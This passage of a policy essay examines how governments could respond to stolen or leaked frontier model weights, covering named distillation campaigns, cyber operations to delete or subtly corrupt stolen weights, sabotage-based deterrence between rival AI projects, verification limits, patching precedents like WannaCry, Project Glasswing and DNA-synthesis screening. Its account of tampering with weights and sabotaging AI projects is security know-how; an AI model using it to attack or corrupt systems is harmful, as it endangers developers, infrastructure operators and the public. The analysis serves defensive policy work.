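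On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint warning about distillation attacks that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies wrote that the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). They listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (CyberScoop).

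The warning should help American developers recognize similar campaigns, and the six companies may lose some customers because of the public accusations. But the memo, cable and warning carried no penalties, and none of them could remove an ability that a Chinese model had already gained. DeepSeek and the others could keep selling or giving away their models.

The April memo also came a month before President Trump's planned trip to China, where he was expected to push for economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A president who suspected China of stealing weights would likewise have to choose between confronting Beijing and protecting other negotiations.

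Officials might well respond faster and more harshly to stolen weights than to distillation. Distillation is legitimate when a developer permits it, so officials first had to show that these companies had broken the rules. The case against someone who copied secret files would be simpler. But American companies could study millions of requests from the distillation campaigns, and the joint warning still came about seven months after Anthropic's disclosure. A state that had stolen the weights could run them on its own computers, leaving American companies no such requests to study.

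### Breaking into the holder's computers

If a foreign state won't give up a stolen model, the United States could try to destroy it. Since 2018, US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, has followed a strategy of disrupting attackers at the source, called "defend forward". The strategy covers hostile activity that falls short of armed conflict. Wasil and colleagues suggest using it to prevent theft. After a theft, Cyber Command would have to target the stolen files rather than the attackers.

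Congress strengthened the legal basis for such operations in the 2019 defense bill. It classified secret military operations in cyberspace as a traditional military activity, so they don't need the separate approval required for covert action. It also allowed the military to take proportionate action in foreign networks against an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. A single theft might not count as a campaign. In that case, the president could rely on his constitutional powers as commander in chief, which are broad but more open to dispute.

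International law is less clear. Some governments hold that breaking into a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty even if it does no damage, while others say it does so only when the effects are serious. If the model is on a rented server in a friendly country, American officials would do better to ask that country's police to seize it than to break into it themselves.

To stop a foreign state from using its copy of the weights, Cyber Command would need to find the network, enter it undetected and identify every computer and backup that holds them. It could then delete the files or damage the equipment. It could also change some of the weights so that the model made subtle mistakes, which might waste months of the holder's work. But a careful holder could detect the change by comparing the file's hash with one recorded after the theft.

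Backups are the biggest problem with deleting stolen weights. If Cyber Command missed one drive in a safe, the holder could restore a two-terabyte model in under three hours, assuming the drive reads 200 megabytes a second. Damaging the chips or the power supply would delay the holder longer, because replacing equipment takes longer than copying a file.

A computer with no outside connection can still be attacked, though it is harder. Stuxnet, a program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, reached isolated control systems at an Iranian nuclear site, probably on USB drives, and damaged around a thousand uranium-enriching centrifuges. But the attackers needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the site. Iran also had to build new centrifuges, whereas the holder of a model could restore deleted weights from another copy.

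In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model in early 2027. The American company notices the transfer and tells the White House, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese company that received the model. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already moved much of its AI computing to a guarded site and cut the site's outside connections. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

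The story is fiction and isn't evidence that a real attack would fail, but its explanation is plausible because a state planning to steal a valuable model has good reason to prepare a secure place to run it. Isolating the model would also limit what the state could do with it. An isolated copy could help design a weapon or a better AI system, but it couldn't attack American hospitals unless somebody connected it to the internet or carried its work to another computer. American spies might notice that activity even if they couldn't reach the model.

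If American spies do get into the holder's network, they may prefer to stay hidden rather than destroy anything, so that they can see what the holder asks the model and warn its intended targets. Deleting the weights would reveal the intrusion and probably end it. A destructive attack would make more sense if the holder were about to do something that a warning couldn't prevent, or if the spies were unusually confident that they had found every backup.

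### Threatening sabotage in advance

The threat of attack might deter a theft, or keep a thief from using the model for the most dangerous purposes. The best-known proposal for such deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

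Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that built AI far beyond human ability might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have strong reasons to sabotage any project that seems close to succeeding. They could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if these failed. Since every state can foresee this, each should hesitate to rush ahead. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already close to this situation, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on clear steps of escalation and keeping data centers away from cities.

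The proposal would work much better against a thief who trains a successor to a stolen model than against one who only runs a copy. Training a successor would take a large data center with a large power supply, which a rival might find and could credibly threaten to disable. A single server can run one stolen copy. The United States would struggle to find that server, and a threat to bomb a foreign country over it would be hard to believe.

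Critics object to the proposal even for large projects. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has argued that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to a dangerous system. A state might attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, and the fear of it could lead states to hide their computers or strike first. Defenders can reply that states will sabotage one another's projects with or without the proposal, so it's better to have known limits.

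A theft would make the observability problem worse. Rivals can look for new data centers and rising power use as signs that a state is building a stronger model. A state that steals the weights gets that model without building anything new, so its rivals could see no warning before it nears the point at which they would attack.

The United States could make a narrower threat that doesn't depend on detecting the theft as it happens, by announcing that if it later traced a stolen model to a state, it would sanction the companies using the model and disrupt any large project to train a successor. This threat is more specific than the general warning Wasil and colleagues suggest, so the thief would know what to expect. It would work only if the state believed American investigators would probably identify it, and US officials would have to follow through even when that upset trade talks.

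### What holders could agree on, and how they could check

If the United States can't destroy a copy that a foreign state has stolen, it may want that state to keep the copy secure, because both governments would be in danger if terrorists got the model. There is a precedent for helping a rival do this. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons that had been aimed at American cities.

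What the two governments could promise depends on what they could check.

| Promise | What inspectors could look at | How a holder could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | The computers the holder shows them | Keep one hard drive |
| Keep the model from others | Guards, networks and staff access at a known site | Hand over an undeclared copy |
| Train no successor | Chips, power use and workloads at large data centers | Use a hidden or foreign data center |
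| Attack nobody with the model | Records from the servers the holder declares | Run another copy elsewhere |

A state's promise to delete the model would be almost worthless without trust. The state can prove that it has the weights, for instance by giving the hash of any section the developer chooses, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy, because inspectors can't search everywhere one might be stored. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because enriched uranium is difficult to make, can't be copied and leaves physical traces.

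A promise not to train a successor would be easier to check, for the same reason that training one would be easier to sabotage. Inspectors could count chips at large data centers and compare power use with the work the holder reports. The holder would probably want inspections of American data centers in return, and American developers would worry that inspectors might learn their secrets. The two sides would also have to agree on how much computing power to allow, since researchers may find ways to improve a model with less.

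A 2015 agreement with China gives some idea of what diplomacy can achieve. That September, while the United States was threatening sanctions, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies the next year, although the decline had started before the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official said China was violating the agreement. The agreement may have reduced theft for a while, but it didn't recover anything hackers had already taken.

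After a theft, American officials may need to talk quickly with a rival government. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. Officials could use such a channel to ask whether a suspicious transfer to a Chinese server was made by the state or by criminals whom China might also want to stop. They could also explain that a defensive operation wasn't the start of a wider attack. China might lie, or it might not answer. Its defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

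Diplomacy can also help when a state shelters the thief without having ordered the theft. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a criminal group that had attacked American companies, after Washington asked it to act. That cooperation soon ended because Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. If Washington made a similar request about stolen weights, the foreign police might seize the model and give it to their own country's intelligence service. American officials should therefore consider who would end up with the files before they tell another government where to find them.

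After a public leak, no agreement could include everyone who has a copy, but governments could still help one another find the people who keep spreading the files. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime with more than 70 members, requires each member to keep a contact available day and night to help preserve evidence. China and Russia aren't members. An American request could get a server's records saved in France or Japan within hours, but copies elsewhere might stay online for as long as their owners wanted.

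## Protecting the likely targets of a leaked model

Mitigation doesn't require finding the people who have the model, so it is still possible after a public leak. Hospitals and companies benefit from fixing their flaws even if the thief never attacks, because criminals with other tools look for the same flaws.

The drawback of protecting a leaked model's possible victims is that officials may have to persuade thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies to update software that the government doesn't control. Containing a traced copy requires agents to find only one computer.

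### What a month's warning achieved in 2017

The best precedent is the leak of NSA hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in August 2016. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run software on another machine without a password. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, and told the company only when it realized it had lost control of the tool.

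Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

The warning did a lot of good. WannaCry couldn't use EternalBlue to break into a computer with the March patch, and without that patch nearly every Windows machine would have been open to attack on the day the tool came out. But 59 days was too short for many organizations to install it. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, although the service's technology office had told them in March and again in April to patch. Some victims elsewhere were still using Windows XP,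 which Microsoft had stopped supporting and didn't patch until after the attack began. Largely by luck, a security researcher halted most of the spread by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before running.

Many computers still lacked the patch on 27 June, 105 days after its release, when Russian military hackers used the same exploit in an attack called NotPetya. NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to enter computers that had the patch.

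The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue used, so it could tell Microsoft exactly what to fix. A developer whose model weights were stolen wouldn't know which software flaws the model could find. To learn them, defenders have to run the same model on their own software before whoever holds the stolen copy does.

### Orders for agencies and warnings for everyone else

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can order federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect a system at once. In December 2020, after Russian spies had hidden malicious code in network software from the company SolarWinds, CISA told agencies on a Sunday to disconnect the software immediately and report back by noon on Monday. These orders, called emergency directives, don't bind private companies, and the military and intelligence agencies have their own arrangements.

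Federal systems may need such orders as much as any others. In June 2026 the Associated Press quoted an anonymous official as saying that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in sensitive and secure government computers during a test, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner's account is secondhand, but the official's milder claim would be enough to justify an urgent search for the same weaknesses if Mythos leaked.

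CISA and the FBI can only advise private operators. A useful warning to a hospital would list the updates to install first and the equipment to take off the internet, and would remind staff to test their backups. Announcing only that a dangerous model has leaked would frighten the hospital without helping it respond. Officials can write a useful warning quickly only if they have already identified the model and know what it does well.

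Officials also have to decide whom to tell. While they have to keep the traced copy secret, they might quietly ask a few software companies to fix flaws in their products faster. If a foreign state is hiding that it has the model, it will probably choose its targets carefully, and officials can privately brief the most likely ones, such as defense contractors and power companies. After a public leak, they can warn everyone at once.

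### Giving defenders the same model

Anthropic has tried a large-scale version of this, although no leak prompted it. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave organizations whose software many others depend on access to its new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and it wanted defenders to find the software's flaws first. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

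After about a month, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

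By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. The partners' figure came from only 33 organizations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. All these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't check most of them.

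After a theft, the developer still has the original model, so defenders could use the same model as the thief to search for flaws. They would find many of the flaws the thief would find, but not all of them, since a model doesn't give the same answers every time and the thief may look in places the defenders missed.

Defenders need permission to use the model fully. Hugging Face lacked that permission when it investigated the July attack and instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Nvidia and 36 other companies then formed an alliance to share open models and security tools that defenders can run themselves.

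Anthropic's solution is to vet defenders in advance. In October it combined its programs into one with three tiers, according to CNA. The least restricted tier is for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government. Having this list ready could save days after a leak. It also gives officials a reason not to repeat the June 2026 order, which cut off access to Mythos 5 for defenders along with everyone else. Attackers can already get a model that is on a file-sharing network, so keeping it from a water company's security team protects almost nobody.

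### Why repairs fall behind

Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 suspected serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

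Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic said customers had used another of its models to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Even so, Punto Informatico reported a total of just over 9,300 patches by October, compared with more than 135,000 flaws, or about 7%. That percentage is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and many flaws were minor.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found a far lower rate in Anthropic's public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes for 37,966 reported findings. Only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, examined 34 of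 the reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Schneier had complained months earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for others to judge its claims.

The public records probably undercount repairs, since Anthropic says maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Garrity also noted that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws he traced to Anthropic. He sees this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggests, but the number could also be low because defenders found the flaws first. Stenberg's complaint is harder to answer, because if officials responded to a leak by sending maintainers thousands of unchecked reports, maintainers could miss the few that mattered.

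Publishing a patch also puts users in more danger until they install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to learn what was wrong. A capable model makes this quicker.

Defenders can avoid some of this by making less of their software reachable. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. One was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. Its developers responded with a version in which people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. That protects against any undiscovered flaw in that code, including those that only the thief's copy of the model would have found.

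### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Software patches can't protect people from a biological weapon, but an attacker with a model's instructions still needs physical materials to make one. One way to get them is to order custom DNA from a company that makes it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and being able to make one. A company can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. It can do this without knowing which model the customer used or whether it was stolen.

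The US government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, and under President Biden it made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Trump's executive order of May 2025 withdrew Biden's framework and promised a replacement within months. In June 2026, with the replacement overdue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and former officials in an open letter asking for mandatory screening.

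The White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. People who receive federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The companies that run the screening software must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't approved.

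Violating the policy can cost a researcher's whole institution its federal funding for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It also won't apply in full until October 2027. If a model that helps with biological weapons leaked before then, officials would rely heavily on suppliers that screen voluntarily.

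Congress could close the gap for private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules. The House has its own bill. NTI hopes Congress will combine the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

### What screening misses

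Foreign suppliers are the most obvious gap in screening. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and an American law can't make a Chinese company screen an order from a third country. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market may lead some foreign suppliers to screen orders, because those that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Suppliers without American customers would not have this incentive.

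Screening software also makes mistakes. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers released fixes before the study appeared. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that software that checks each piece of DNA separately can miss a toxin sequence split across several pieces in one order. They built a tool that checks the whole order. It made no errors on their test data, as Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reported, but real orders will be messier.

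Some attackers don't need to order DNA. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army scientist, who would have had the bacteria at work. A state with its own weapons program can make its own DNA, so screening orders adds little protection against a foreign state that holds a copy of the model. Screening is most useful after a public leak, when the new danger comes from people with few skills and no laboratory supplier of their own.

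Public health measures are the remaining defense against attackers who get past other safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, lists stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak monitoring, and drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert on biosecurity and offers these as examples.

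### Whether restricting a model only buys time

Toner argues more broadly that such defenses should come first. She accepts that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But although the first model with a given ability is expensive to train, others can reproduce that ability for less each year. What once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer within only a couple of years. A government that tried to keep the ability from everyone forever would have to watch more and more people, with decreasing success. She calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare.

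She mainly criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. As she describes it, the paper would keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and strengthening safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that decades of nuclear controls were enormously costly and could be enforced only because a weapon needs enriched uranium. Leaked weights have no comparable bottleneck.

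In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for reducing the harm done by AI abilities that have already spread. They propose that society avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage afterward. Countries also have a selfish reason to invest early. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that handles AI accidents and attacks well will keep more of the technology's benefits and could overtake a rival that built the best models first.

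The opposing view is that some harms have no adequate defense, however long people prepare. ChinaTalk notes that biosecurity can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. A vaccine developed after an outbreak comes too late for its first victims. Some power stations and water plants use decades-old control equipment that their owners can't patch or afford to replace quickly. Someone who holds this view would respond to such dangers by restricting the model for as long as possible, even if the restrictions had serious drawbacks.

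Delay is valuable when there is no good defense, because fewer people can attack in the meantime. But it doesn't create a defense, and if Toner is right about costs, it eventually ends. She also supports limited restrictions that postpone the spread of an ability, and she admits that the buffer may be too short to prevent disaster. So the two sides could agree on guarding weights closely and acting fast after a theft. They would still disagree about how much surveillance to accept once similar models are cheap and common.

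### How long containment has to hold

If containment mainly delays others from getting a model's abilities, its value depends on how soon they would have had those abilities anyway. In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

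A gap that short reduces the harm added by some leaks. If an open-weight model matches a developer's model four months after its release, someone who steals the developer's model at three months gets a head start of about one month. Mythos Preview fits the longer end of the range. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and by November Zhipu's open-weight model could reportedly build complete exploits about as well. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, their lead in that skill would have lasted less than eight months.

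But defenders can need longer than that, and a leak takes away time they were counting on.

| Defense | Time |
|---|---|
| Average repair of a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks |
| Microsoft's patch to WannaCry, with many computers still unpatched | 59 days |
| Microsoft's patch to NotPetya, with many still unpatched | 105 days |
| Issue of the DNA screening policy to full force | About 11 months |
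| Publication of the coronavirus genome to the first US vaccine authorization | 11 months |

Four months might be enough to repair the most important software if everyone hurried, though, judging by the Glasswing figures, they probably wouldn't finish. Four months is much too short for the biological defenses. The public leak ends the buffer immediately for everyone. Each month that agents keep the traced copy from spreading gives software companies another month to fix the flaws they find with the developer's copy.

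The estimates of the gap are also averages across released models. A model that is far ahead may have no open-weight equivalent for years, especially in the skill that makes it dangerous. For example, an open-weight model can match it on most tests but still lag in biology because its developer filtered the training data.

A leak or theft is worse if the developer has never released the model. If the developer plans to use it privately for six months before selling it, a thief who takes it on the first day gains ten months even with a four-month gap. The gap may also be longer, since rivals can't distill a model whose answers they never see. Toner excludes this kind of danger from her argument, which concerns abilities that everyone will eventually have. A state that uses a stolen model to speed up its own AI research may keep moving ahead of what is publicly available, so containment might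 never stop mattering. Defenders outside the company would also be unprepared, because they would never have tested their systems against the model. The developer could help by letting a few of them run those tests as soon as it finds a dangerous ability, even if it never intends to sell the model.
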